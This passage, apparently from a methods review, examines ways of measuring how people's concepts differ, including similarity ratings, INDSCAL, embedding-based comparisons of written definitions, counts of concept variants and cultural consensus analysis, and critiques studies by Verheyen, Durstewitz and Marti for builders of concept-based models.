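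Written definitions can preserve relations between properties that feature lists separate. For example, a participant can write that a game is something people play *in order to* win. However, people fall back on dictionary phrases and, as in feature lists, leave out properties that don't distinguish the concept from others. Free association, in which participants write the first words that come to mind, is quicker. One public dataset contains such responses from 83,864 people to 12,218 cue words. But the cue words appear without context, so one person may respond to "club" as a place to dance and another as a stick.

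Durstewitz used that dataset to compare how similar people's associations were for each of 7,619 concepts. Associations were more similar for concrete words, as expected from the studies of abstract and concrete words, but the correlation was only 0.166 after allowing for the number of meanings each word has. Concreteness therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how similar people's associations are, so a team that wants to know whether people share the concept "has street lamps" should ask them, even if it sounds concrete.

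### Questions about similarity

In pairwise rating, participants see two items at a time and rate how similar they are, typically on a scale from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9, until they have rated every pair. The ratings depend on which aspect of the items people compare. A knife is like an axe because both cut, and like a fork because both lie on the table. Two people who know the same things about knives and forks may rate them differently because one was thinking of use and the other of shape. A team that cares about one aspect should name it in the question. People's use of the scale can also drift during a long session, because they make their first ratings before they know how much the items differ. Verheyen, White and Storms (2020), in *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating*, dealt with this by keeping all the items on the screen and highlighting two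 at a time.

In a three-item choice task, the participant sees a target, such as "axe", and picks the more similar of two options, such as "saw" and "gecko". There is no rating scale, so participants can't differ in how leniently or strictly they use it. Their answers still depend on the respect in which they compare the items, but the options partly determine this. When the alternative to "saw" is "gecko", the question becomes whether the target is a tool.

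In spatial arrangement, participants drag pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together, and software records all the distances at once. The task is fast because moving one picture changes its distance from all the others. But a screen has only two dimensions, so someone who has arranged vegetables by colour and taste cannot also arrange them by how they are cooked. Verheyen and colleagues also found that the screen affected the distribution of the data. In their pairwise ratings, most pairs were very dissimilar and a few were close, which is the pattern that separate clusters produce. The arrangements had the opposite skew, averaging 0.32 against −1.07 for the ratings. A team that wants to know whether a domain consists of distinct clusters or gradual differences should not use a method that favours one of the answers.

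In free sorting, participants put items into as many groups as they like. Each pair of items is scored only as 0 (same group) or 1 (different groups), so a person who puts axe, saw and hammer together can't express that the axe is closer to the saw than to the hammer. In hierarchical sorting, participants repeatedly merge the two most similar items or groups, and the step at which each pair is joined gives a more graded measure of similarity.

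Giordano, Guastavino and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Methods for Collecting and Modeling Dissimilarity Data*, had 120 people judge sets of 20 sounds by pairwise rating, free sorting or hierarchical sorting. Ratings were the most reliable and free sorting the least. A method was more reliable if a new group of the same size would give more similar averages. The averages from ratings and free sorting shared 61% of their variance. They recommend sorting only when strictly necessary. In that case, they suggest having people form a fairly small number of groups and then merge them, since this kept over 95% of the information in a full hierarchical sort. They calculated this from the full sorts and did not test the shorter procedure on new participants.

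### What thirty items cost

Thirty items make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs and 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 sets of three. Sixty items make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three. The table shows what one person has to do under each method with 30 items.

| Method | Work for one person | Aspect of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Membership or typicality | 30 answers per category | Extension |
| Feature listing | 30 lists, or about 300 features at ten each | Intension, without the obvious |
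| Feature verification | 17,400 answers if there are 580 features | Features the person accepts |
| Pairwise rating | 435 ratings, 20 to 27 minutes | Similarity, in whatever respects come to mind |
| Choices among three | A sample from the 4,060 sets | Relative similarity |
| Spatial arrangement | One arrangement, about 7 minutes | Similarity in at most two dimensions |
| Free sorting | One set of groups | Coarse similarity |
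| Written definitions | 30 short texts | Intension, in the person's own words |

The times for pairwise rating and arrangement come from Verheyen and colleagues' participants, who took about 3.7 seconds per pair with 16 items and 2.8 seconds with 32. At that pace, one person would need three to four hours to judge all 4,060 sets of three from 30 items, so researchers use a sample of the sets. Suresh and colleagues collected 200 choices from each of 18 people and estimated that about a tenth of the 3,600 total would have been enough to place the 30 items in a three-dimensional space. So small a sample is enough only if researchers pool different people's answers. Each participant saw a different random sample, so it was hard to compare participants.

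Fast methods also need more participants. With 16 items, arranging took about three minutes and completing a full set of ratings took seven, but Verheyen and colleagues calculated that they would need 84 arrangers on average to match the reliability of 24 raters. With only eight items, arranging saved no time. Sorting sounds took between a fifth and a half less time than rating them, and Giordano and colleagues estimate that sorting has little advantage with fewer than 30 sounds. Words and photographs take less time to inspect than sounds, so the estimates for sounds apply to them only roughly.

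### From judgments to a space

Researchers usually turn the 435 numbers into a map to see the pattern in them. The standard tool is multidimensional scaling. *Multidimensional scaling* (Hout, Papesh and Goldinger, 2012) describes it as a family of techniques for making the relations in a complex data set visible. A program gives every item a position, compares the distances between positions with the dissimilarities people reported, and moves the items to make the mismatch as small as it can. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions, which should be large enough to keep dissimilar items apart but small enough to avoid fitting noise.

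Other kinds of data need one more step. For feature lists, the analyst first computes how much two items' features overlap. If an axe and a saw have four features each and share three, their cosine similarity is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75 and their distance is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. For choices among three items, the program moves the items on the map until the option people picked is usually the closer one. The analyst can test the map by checking how well it predicts choices the program did not use.

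An ordinary map of this kind is one map for everybody. The individual-differences scaling model, known as INDSCAL, lets people differ in a limited way: they share the dimensions but give them different weights. According to the Psychometric Society, Horan proposed the model in 1969, and it became widely known once Carroll and Chang had shown, in 1970, how to estimate all of its parameters. If *x* stands for an item's position on dimension *s*, and *w* for the weight that person *k* gives that dimension, then the distance between items *i* and *j* for that person, in the notation of the reference page *individual difference scaling*, is

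d_ijk = √( Σ_s w_ks · (x_is − x_js)² ).

Suppose we describe three animals on two dimensions, kind (bird 0, mammal 1) and habitat (sea 0, land 1). The penguin is at (0, 0), the eagle at (0, 1) and the seal at (1, 0). Ana gives kind a weight of 4 and habitat a weight of 1. Ben reverses these weights.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin and eagle | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Penguin and seal | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
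| Eagle and seal | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Ana thinks the penguin is most like the eagle, while Ben thinks it is most like the seal. Averaging their distances puts it equally far from both, which neither of them believes. INDSCAL instead estimates the positions and the weights from the two columns of distances. Rotating an ordinary map doesn't change its distances, so its axes have no particular meaning. But because Ana and Ben stretch the map in different directions, only one orientation fits them both, and the analyst can try to name its axes.

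Harshman points out in *PARAFAC2* that INDSCAL describes items only by dimensions at right angles to each other, which suits properties that vary independently but is awkward for ones that go together, such as an animal's size and strength. More importantly, Ana and Ben have to agree on where each animal lies. If Ben thought penguins were mammals, no choice of weights would express it. INDSCAL therefore captures disagreement about which properties matter, but not the disagreement about which things have them that spoils training labels. It also needs a full set of similarity judgments from each person, so it can't use a pool of choices to which everyone contributed a few.

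### Why averages are stable when people are not

Suresh and colleagues tested whether a map of a domain depends on who provides the data and how they are collected. They compared three data sets on 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians: the Dutch feature lists from Belgian students, 3,600 choices among three items by American online workers, and ratings of all 435 pairs by ten other American online workers. They made a map of the 30 items from each data set and compared the distances between items. The maps from features and choices shared 96% of the variation in these distances, those from features and ratings shared 84%, and those from choices and ratings shared 72%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that human conceptual structure is remarkably robust to language, culture and method.

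The choice of items helps to explain these high figures. Tools and reptiles are so different that any sensible task will separate them, and 225 of the 435 pairs consist of one tool and one reptile. In a randomly drawn triplet, exactly one of the two options shares the target's category 52% of the time. If two people always chose that option when there was one, and otherwise picked at random, they would agree on 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 76% of the triplets. The actual agreement was 75%. The participants may also have agreed about finer distinctions, but their level of agreement is not evidence that they did, and Suresh and colleagues note that the maps show little structure within each category.

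Their analysis also removed some disagreement before the comparison. They counted a feature as true of an item if at least one of the four raters had accepted it, so they treated a feature that split the raters three to one the same as one that all four accepted. The result is good evidence that groups of people divide tools from reptiles in the same way across two languages, but it is little evidence about whether two people in either group would agree on what counts as a tool.

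Even a finely detailed average can be stable while individuals differ widely. Averaging over *n* unrelated people does not change the shared part of their ratings, but it divides the variance of the personal and changing parts by *n*. With 24 people, averaging removes 96% of that variance, including variance from lasting personal differences that a builder may want to know about.

Verheyen and colleagues' data make it possible to see how large those differences were. They report the reliability *R* of the average of 24 people, and rearranging the formula for the reliability of an average gives the typical correlation *r* between two individuals:

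r = R / (n − (n − 1)·R).

The table gives the result for both methods, with 16 items in each category. The last column shows the correlation Verheyen and colleagues reported between an individual's ratings and an individual's arrangement.

| Category | Reliability of averages (ratings, arrangements) | Two people's ratings | Two people's arrangements | One rating set and one arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
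| Sports | 0.97, 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.94, 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Vehicles | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Birds | 0.96, 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Two people's ratings of vegetables correlate at only about 0.4, but the average ratings have a reliability of 0.94 and correlate between 0.87 and 0.95 across methods. Anyone who saw only the averages would think people hold nearly the same concept of a vegetable.

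Ordinary differences between people are enough to account for the correlations in the last column, so those correlations don't prove that arrangements misrepresent the people who make them. Nobody in the experiment judged the same category by both methods, so each correlation compares two different people. If the two methods measured the same shared structure and people differed as much as the middle columns indicate, the correlations should be about 0.38, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.32 (the square root of the product of the two middle columns). The figures in the last column are almost exactly these values.

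Verheyen and colleagues nevertheless advise against using arrangements to study individual differences, with good reason. Someone who has more than two dimensions in mind can't show them all on a screen, so two people who think of vegetables in the same way may arrange them differently because they chose to show different dimensions. This could explain the lower agreement between arrangers in the table, but so could carelessness.

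### Written definitions as points in a space

Bellezza matched separate statements. In a 2026 preprint, Durstewitz and Buehler compared sentence embeddings instead. The embedding model they used turns a text into a list of 768 numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

The 125 participants came from 18 countries, and their mean age was 26. Sixty percent were students, and 81% were not native speakers of English, although all had to report an advanced level. Each person completed sentences such as "A plant is..." for nine concepts, in 100 to 150 characters. Durstewitz and Buehler discarded 13 unusable answers, corrected the spelling, removed the opening words and ran the rest through the embedding model. For each concept, they then computed the dissimilarity of every two people's definitions. If **v**_i is the list of numbers for person *i*'s definition,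 scaled to length 1, then

δ_ij = (1 − **v**_i · **v**_j) / 2,

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for opposite ones. They split each dissimilarity into four parts,

δ_ij = α + a_i + a_j + ε_ij,

where α is the average for the concept, a_i is how much farther than average person *i* is from everyone else, a_j is the same for person *j*, and ε_ij is whatever is special to that pair. With τ² for the variance of the person terms and σ² for the variance of the pair terms, the two measures are

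- sharedness: S = 1 − α
- idiosyncrasy: I = 2τ² / (2τ² + σ²).

| Concept | Sharedness | Idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0.787 | 0.687 |
| Flower | 0.814 | 0.701 |
| Rose | 0.846 | 0.695 |
| Clothing | 0.809 | 0.666 |
| Jacket | 0.847 | 0.725 |
| Blazer | 0.833 | 0.690 |
| Game | 0.789 | 0.646 |
| Board game | 0.815 | 0.697 |
| Chess | 0.822 | 0.689 |

In each of the three families, people's definitions of the broadest concept were the least alike. Definitions of living things were no more alike than those of clothes or games. Each family had only one concept at each level of breadth, so these results are weak evidence at most.

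One person's definition of a rose and another's definition of a jacket would have a sharedness of about 0.67. Most of the range below that is never used, so a sharedness of 0.787 does not mean "79% shared". One person's definition of a rose and another's definition of a flower would score about 0.80, slightly higher than two people's definitions of "plant". This may reflect how people differ, or the embedding model may spread out texts about plants more than texts about flowers. Durstewitz and Buehler warn that equal distances need not mean equal differences in meaning.

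Idiosyncrasy is even easier to misread, because it measures whether a person's distance from others is consistent across partners, not whether it is stable over time. Values between 0.646 and 0.725 mean that about two thirds of the variation between pairs comes from some people being far from everybody and others being close to everybody. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as support for stable personal concepts, but each person defined each concept only once, and one unusual sentence is far from all 124 others whether its writer has an unusual concept or was in an unusual mood.

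A high value doesn't mean that people fall into groups, either. If half the participants gave one definition of "game", word for word, and the other half gave another, everyone would be equally far from the rest on average. The person terms would all be zero, so idiosyncrasy would be 0 even though the population had split cleanly in two. The split would show up in the pair terms, which the measure treats as residue. Estimating how many variants of a concept a population holds therefore takes a different analysis.

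### Does a definition predict its author's choices?

Durstewitz and Buehler also tested whether the definitions predict how people use the concepts. For each concept, participants twice chose which of two descriptions better fitted their own understanding. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description whose embedding was closer to that of the person's definition. These predictions were correct for 63% of 2,102 choices (95% confidence interval 60.8% to 65.1%). The ceiling on accuracy was 89%, based on three questions that participants answered again later in the session.

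In a further test that they had not planned in advance, Durstewitz and Buehler predicted each person's choices from other people's definitions. These predictions were right 60.6% of the time, while predictions from the person's own definition were more accurate by 2.4 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.0. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small, since a stranger's definition provides more than 10 of the 13 points by which the method beats guessing.

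A cruder method would have done better than either. Based on the published counts of how many people chose each description, always guessing the more popular one would have been right 72% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, since this method uses other people's choices and the definitions do not. But a builder can collect those choices, and the majority choice on the same examples predicted users' judgments better than each user's own written definition did.

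Even so, the small gap does not prove that people's concepts are nearly the same, because the measurement is imprecise. All but one of 115 people chose a T-shirt over a pair of shoes as the better example of clothing, yet the main embedding model predicted those choices correctly only 63.5% of the time, compared with about 94% for two other models. On one question about blazers, the three models scored 72%, 77% and 28%. A method that mispredicts near-unanimous judgments will miss many personal ones too, so the true personal share could be well above 2.4 points.

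The gap also doesn't prove that the personal part lasts, because participants wrote the definitions and made the choices in a single session. Someone who had walked past a rose bush that morning might define a rose as a garden plant and then choose the bush over the Valentine's gift, but do neither a month later. Durstewitz and Buehler acknowledge that people can remember what they answered a few minutes ago, so the 89% ceiling has the same weakness. To settle the matter, researchers would need to run a second session some weeks later and check whether people's old definitions still predict their new choices better than other people's old definitions do. Until then, the preprint supports only the claim that definitions carry a little information about the person at the time of writing.

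The same technique could help a team find out whether users who differ in some attribute also tend to differ in what they mean by a concept. Durstewitz compared differences in people's associations with differences in their age for 25 social and political concepts. The correlation was significant for 10 of them, including "education" and "society", but was never much above 0.2.

He also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer the association task 20 times for each of 25 sensitive concepts, such as ones related to violence and discrimination. For 22 of the concepts, the model's answers were closer to people's answers than people's answers were to each other, as one would expect of answers near the average. But the distances among human answers varied about 3.4 times as much as those among the model's. Asking one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people.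 A team might use a model to draft a list of features for people to verify, but not to find out how much people differ.

### Which method for which purpose

To find out whether labellers and users will apply a concept in the same way, a team should ask both groups to judge whether it applies to the same real inputs, including many borderline ones, and ask them again a few weeks later. No other method measures what the training labels record. If the model will output degrees of membership, participants should rate the inputs on the same scale.

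Feature listing is the best start for a team that doesn't yet know which concepts to include. Asking a few dozen people for around ten features per item will bring up the properties they think are worth mentioning. Having each participant then verify the features adds the obvious ones they didn't mention and shows which features people disagree about. The remaining feature names still need the membership test, because people can agree that herons have long beaks but disagree about which other birds do.

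Pairwise ratings analyzed with INDSCAL are the best method for studying which properties matter most to different people, for instance whether radiologists and surgeons group the same scans differently. Thirty items is close to the practical maximum for one sitting. The items should come from a single domain, since people would largely agree on how to separate a mixture of tools and reptiles, and that agreement wouldn't show how their concepts differ.

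Choices among three items, pooled across people, or spatial arrangements are adequate when a study needs only a map of the group's average and has too many items to rate in pairs. Sorting is the fallback for very large sets. None of these methods should be used as evidence that individuals agree.

Definitions are most useful after a disagreement has been found. If two labellers disagree about the same ten photographs, reading their definitions may show that they were applying different standards. When there are thousands of definitions, embeddings can help researchers choose which ones to read.

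Even the quicker method takes a long time for a whole concept set. Judging the 112 attributes in the bird data on 30 photographs each requires 3,360 answers per person, which would take about three hours at the pace of the pairwise ratings, not counting any repeat session. A team can instead pilot all the concepts on a few photographs, calculate Huynh's ratio for each, and reserve the longer test and the second session for the concepts where raters differ most.

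## Estimating how many versions of a concept a population holds

A pilot study can show that raters disagree about a concept without showing whether they fall into groups. Twenty people who disagree about "long beak" may hold two versions of the concept, with ten people sharing each, or twenty different versions. If there are two, the model builder can train on one and explain it to the people who hold the other, or offer both. If there are twenty, the builder probably has to drop the concept or replace it with a measurement.

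A variant is a version of a concept held by a group of people whose judgments about it are alike. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the variants of ten animal concepts and ten concepts of American politicians.

### Two experiments on animals and politicians

In the first experiment, half of the 1,799 American online workers judged similarity among animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale) and half among politicians, who ranged from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each person received one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others from the same set was more similar to it. The nine others make 36 pairs, and each person judged every pair twice, for a total of 72 choices. About 90 people judged each target. For each choice, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree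 with them.

In the second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians. Marti and colleagues kept the words that came up more than once, 105 for each domain, and asked another 1,000 people whether each one applied ("Is a finch smart?"). Each person gave 420 answers, judging two animals or two politicians twice on each of the 105 adjectives.

People gave the same answer both times on 88% of the similarity choices and 86% of the adjectives, but they were less consistent with one another. Most agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, and that Trump is rich and not humble, but they split over whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting. Marti and colleagues point out that such a split may come from different understandings of "graceful" rather than of "seal", but that is just as much of a problem for a CBM.

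### How the clustering model groups people

To count variants, Marti and colleagues treated each person's first answers about a target as a string of binary choices and grouped people with similar strings. Their model leaves the number of groups open and scores every possible grouping by how simple it is and how well it explains the answers. A search program then samples groupings in proportion to their scores.

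The score for simplicity comes from a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, after a story in which customers enter a restaurant one by one and choose a table. Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. If ten people are seated, the eleventh joins a table of four with probability 4/11 and starts a new table with probability 1/11. For *n* people in *k* groups of sizes x₁ to x_k, the probability of a grouping is

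Γ(θ) · θᵏ / Γ(n + θ) · Π Γ(x_i),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and θ sets how readily new tables appear. Marti and colleagues set θ to 1, which reduces the formula to Π (x_i − 1)! / n!.

Marti and colleagues compare this preference for few groups to Ockham's razor, but the preference is mild. Before any answers are included, the model's expected number of variants among 100 people is about five, and the probability that all 100 share one is only 1%. The near-zero probability they report for a single shared variant was therefore already low before the answers were included. Still, the answers had a large influence on the result. Marti and colleagues found similar numbers when they ran the model with every grouping equally likely, which raises the initial expected number for 100 people to nearly 30.

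The score for fit is a beta-binomial likelihood. It assumes that everyone in a group has the same probability *p* of choosing a given option on a given question. The model doesn't know *p*, so it averages over all possible values, using a beta distribution that says how plausible each value is. If *a* people in the group chose one option and *b* chose the other, the group's score on that question is

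B(a + α, b + α) / B(α, α),

where B is the beta function. The program multiplies these scores over all questions and groups.

The parameter α sets how much disagreement to expect within a group. A small α makes values of *p* near 0 or 1 the most plausible, so that members of a group nearly always answer alike. Under this distribution, two members agree on a question with probability

(1 + α) / (1 + 2α).

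With α = 0.16, this is 1.16 / 1.32 = 0.88, which is how often people repeated their own answers. So the model treats people as holding the same variant if they agree with one another about as often as one person gives the same answer again a few minutes later.

In the two-person case, the score for putting both people in one group is 1.76 times the score for keeping them apart if they give the same answer to a question, and 0.24 times that score if they give different answers. One disagreement therefore offsets about two and a half agreements. Over 36 questions, the model groups the two together if they disagree on 10 or fewer, and otherwise separates them.

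Larger groups can contain more disagreement. If a question is hard for everybody and the answers divide evenly, the model can set *p* for that question near one half and keep the group together with little penalty. Splitting the group helps only if the same people differ from the rest on several questions. This keeps a few confusing questions from creating variants on their own, which is a strength of the method. In their work on cartoon faces, Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction between ambiguity, where an example is unclear to everyone, and conceptual diversity, where people confidently give different answers.

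### How many variants they found

The ranges in the table run across the ten concepts in each domain.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Variants in the sample, from similarity choices | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Variants in the sample, from adjectives | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant, from similarity choices | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

The chance that two people share a variant is easier to use than the number of variants because it limits how many people the most common variant can cover. If two random people share a variant with probability *s*, the most common variant covers between *s* and √*s* of the population. Labels that followed the most common variant would therefore suit between 14% and 37% of people for the animal with the lowest chance of sharing, and between 70% and 84% for the animal with the highest. For every politician, the most common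 variant covers at most 57% of people. A fixed concept could work reasonably well for some of these animals and badly for others, even though all ten are ordinary nouns.

Marti and colleagues also estimated how many variants exist in the whole population, including ones that nobody in the sample held. Their estimates ranged from about 5 to 50 variants per concept for the similarity choices and from 6 to 66 for the adjectives.

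### From a sample to a population

The method behind these estimates comes from ecology. A biologist who catches 100 beetles of eleven species wants to know how many species she missed. If many of the eleven turned up only once, others have probably escaped the net, whereas if she caught every species many times, few are likely to be missing. The Chao1 estimator turns this reasoning into a formula,

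estimated total = S + ((n − 1) / n) · f₁² / (2·f₂),

where *S* is the number of kinds seen, *n* is the sample size, f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If f₂ is zero, f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2 replaces the last fraction. Marti and colleagues used an extended version that also takes account of kinds seen three and four times.

Suppose a clustering program sorts 100 people into groups of 40, 25, 15, 8, 4, 2 and 2, and leaves four people who match nobody. That makes eleven variants, four of them with one holder and two with a pair. The estimate is

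11 + 0.99 × 4² / (2 × 2) = 11 + 3.96,

or about 15 variants in the population. The extended version gives the same answer here, because no variant has exactly three holders. To find the chance that two people share a variant, take the number of pairs within each group, 780 + 300 + 105 + 28 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 1,221, and divide by all 4,950 pairs, which gives 25%. The three largest groups together contain 80% of the people.

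Reporting that a population holds 15 variants of a concept could lead to very different decisions than reporting that three variants cover 80% of people, even though both describe the same population. The estimate of 15 is also unstable because it depends heavily on the few people in the sample with unusual variants.

| Change to the grouping | Variants seen | Estimated total | Two people share one |
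|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 15 | 25% |
| Two of the unmatched people turn out to be alike | 10 | 11 | 25% |
| One of the pairs turns out to be two variants | 12 | 30 | 25% |

Moving one person can double the estimate without noticeably changing the chance that two people share a variant. Careless participants make the problem worse, because someone who answers at random resembles nobody and the program will usually put them in a group of their own. If the four unmatched people were answering at random, the population estimate should be 7 rather than 15. Marti and colleagues excluded no participants from their analysis, so careless answers may have raised some of their higher estimates.

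A builder should therefore pay little attention to the total. What matters is how many users hold the variant that the labels follow, and how often everyone else would disagree with those labels on real inputs. If a share p_v of users holds variant *v*, and that variant differs from the labels on a share d_v of inputs, then the average user disagrees with

Σ p_v · d_v

of the labels. Suppose the labels in the example follow the group of 40. The group of 25 differs from them on only 2% of photographs, the group of 15 on 30%, and the remaining 20 people on 10%. The average user then disagrees with 0.5 + 4.5 + 2 = 7% of the labels. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the group of 15, so the builder should concentrate on this group even though it is smaller than the group of 25.

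### What the counts depend on

The number of variants depends partly on the questions asked. For penguins, five of the other animals in the experiment are birds and four live in the sea, which makes 20 pairs of one bird and one sea animal. A person who compares penguins by kind picks the bird in all 20 pairs, and a person who compares them by habitat picks the sea animal. They disagree on at least 20 of the 36 questions, far more than the 10 that would still place them in the same group. Yet both may accept exactly the same animals as penguins, in which case they would label every photograph alike and *d* in the formula above would be zero.

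Marti and colleagues acknowledge that the basis of comparison matters, but argue that different answers still indicate some underlying difference. That is reasonable for a study of how people think. However, the counts do not directly measure differences in how people would label a CBM's inputs. A builder who wants to know about those differences has to cluster people's judgments of the inputs themselves. *Avoiding Conflict*, a 2021 paper on how speakers coordinate, also warns that people who behave similarly on similarity tasks may not have identical concepts.

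Estimates can depend heavily on the choice of questions and the size of the sample. In an earlier experiment, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) asked 104 people about borderline cases of 20 everyday and political words, such as whether "a murderer is killed" is justice or injustice. Borderline cases should bring out more variants than comparisons of familiar animals, but the population estimate was only about five per word, or seven if every grouping is assumed equally likely. Each word had ten sentences and fewer than fifty people, compared with 36 questions and about 90 people for each animal. Adding sentences, up to the ten, did not raise the estimates much, but adding people did for most words.

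Both sets of answers came from one sitting, so memory may have inflated repeat agreement and made α too small. The 2019 experiment reduced this risk by rewording the repeated questions, so that "a 17-year-old" became "an individual who is almost 18". Agreement was still 86%, although Martí and colleagues had first dropped nine people who scored 70% or lower. Rewording makes it harder to recognise a question, but people can still remember their opinion of a 17-year-old.

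*Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs*, the lead author's doctoral dissertation (Martí, 2021), reports an earlier analysis of the animal and politician data with α at half and double its usual value, which shows how much this setting matters.

| α | Repeat agreement this assumes | Animal variants | Politician variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 93% | 5 to 9 | 7 to 11 |
| 0.16 | 88% | 4 to 10 | 7 to 12 |
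| 0.32 | 80% | 3 to 12 | 7 to 12 |

Even if true repeat agreement were 80%, every concept would still have at least three variants, so memory alone cannot explain the result. However, the dissertation found at most 12 variants for politicians, while the published paper found up to 19 using the same answers and the same α of 0.16. The two works print different formulas for the likelihood, which may explain the difference. The count changed more between the two analyses than it did when α was halved or doubled. The chance that two people share a variant of an animal concept was between 25% and 50% in the dissertation and between 14% and 70% in the paper, while the chance for politicians was nearly the same in both.

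Because each person was tested in a single session, the study also cannot show whether the variants last. Someone who happens to think about habitat at the start will probably keep doing so for 72 questions, and the model will count that passing choice as part of the person's concept. Marti and colleagues take the consistency of the answers as evidence against the view that people rebuild a concept each time they use it, but retesting under constant conditions cannot rule that view out. Clustering answers from a second session a month later would show whether pairs of people who shared a variant still do.

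Clustering also produces groups when people differ only by degrees. For example, if people vary smoothly in how much weight they give to habitat when they judge penguins, their answers flip from bird to sea animal one pair after another as the weight increases, so people near each other on the scale give similar answers. The model cannot represent a scale and would divide this one into several variants. Marti and colleagues note that their model ignores correlations between items. On their map, which places people with similar answers close together, each cluster mostly occupied its own region, but slices of a continuous scale would do the same.

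Comparing models, as Verheyen and Storms did for category judgments, could show whether the groups are real. A builder can hold back some of each person's answers and check whether that person's group predicts those answers better than a continuous model such as INDSCAL does.

Marti and colleagues regard their counts as conservative, because more questions or a more varied group of participants might reveal more variants. This may well be true of differences between people in general, but it does not show that the counts of discrete variants are too low, because cutting continuous scales into separate variants raises the counts. The agreement between the two experiments does not settle the matter either. Marti and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the counts for each concept in the similarity and adjective experiments, but any two lists of positive numbers tend to have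 a high cosine similarity. If the counts in each experiment averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 3.5 and were unrelated between experiments, the cosine similarity would still be around 0.89.

### An agreement figure that cannot be raw agreement

Marti and colleagues also report that reliability between people averaged 50% across concepts, ranging from 33% to 62%, and say this means that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. Readers are likely to remember this figure, but it cannot be the plain rate at which two people give the same answer. If a share *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability

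p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below one half. In a sample of 90 people, the minimum is 49%, when they split 45 to 45. Averaging over 36 questions can't bring it down to 33%.

The article's main text does not define the figure. It may be corrected for chance, with 0% meaning the agreement expected from coin-flipping and 100% meaning perfect agreement. In that case, a figure of 50% would mean that two people agree 75% of the time. Without its definition, the figure is not safe to quote as a rate of disagreement, but a builder who needs that rate can calculate it from the published answers.

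### People's guesses about agreement

People were poor at telling when others disagreed with them. They guessed, on average, that about two thirds of other participants would share their response, whether the actual share was close to zero or as high as about 80%. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above 80%. Most participants believed they were in the majority even when almost no one else had given their answer.

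Martí and colleagues describe this as overestimating agreement, but it would be more precise to say that people don't know when they are in a minority. If 80% of people choose one option and everyone guesses that two thirds will agree with them, the majority guess too low by 13 percentage points and the minority guess too high by 47. Yet the average guess, 67%, is close to the average level of agreement, which is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. When a question splits people evenly, the same guess is too high for everyone. This helps explain why overestimates were so common in the 2019 experiment, for which Martí and colleagues had looked for cases that would divide people.

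This is why labellers who hold a rare variant are unlikely to point it out. The guesses still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with actual agreement, so a builder could use labellers' guesses to choose which photographs to check first. The builder would still have to compare their labels to find where they differ.

### Testing whether one answer key fits everyone

Cultural consensus analysis tests whether a population holds more than one version of a concept, which a builder may want to know before counting versions. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced it in 1986, in *Culture as Consensus*, for anthropologists who ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers. It uses how often people agree to estimate how well each person knows the answers, and checks whether one set of answers could have produced the pattern of agreement.

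The method makes three assumptions:

- One answer key applies to everyone in the group.
- People answer independently, so any agreement between them comes from the key.
- Each person has a fixed competence *D*, which is the probability of knowing the answer, and it is the same for every question.

A person who doesn't know the answer guesses, and on a yes-or-no question the guess is right half the time. Two people with competences D_i and D_j both know the answer with probability D_i·D_j, and then they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. The expected proportion of matches is therefore

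M = D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j) / 2,

which rearranges to

2M − 1 = D_i·D_j.

Correcting for guessing in this way leaves a score that depends only on the two people's competences. Two people who match on 90% of questions have a corrected score of 0.8, and two who match on half have a score of zero.

The analyst puts the corrected scores for all pairs in a table and runs a factor analysis on it. If one key fits everyone, a single factor accounts for the whole table apart from noise, and each person's loading on that factor is an estimate of their competence. By the usual rule of thumb, one key fits if the largest factor's eigenvalue, which measures its size, is at least three times the next largest and no one's estimated competence is negative.

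Suppose four labellers judge whether the birds in 20 photographs have long beaks. Carla and Dev agree on 18 photographs, and so do Elif and Finn, which gives each pair a corrected score of 0.8. The result depends on how often Carla and Dev agree with Elif and Finn. (The eigenvalues below also use 0.8 for each person's match with themselves, a value that software would normally estimate.)

| Matches between the two pairs | Corrected score | Largest eigenvalue | Next eigenvalue | Ratio |
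|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 | No second factor |
| 15 of 20 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |

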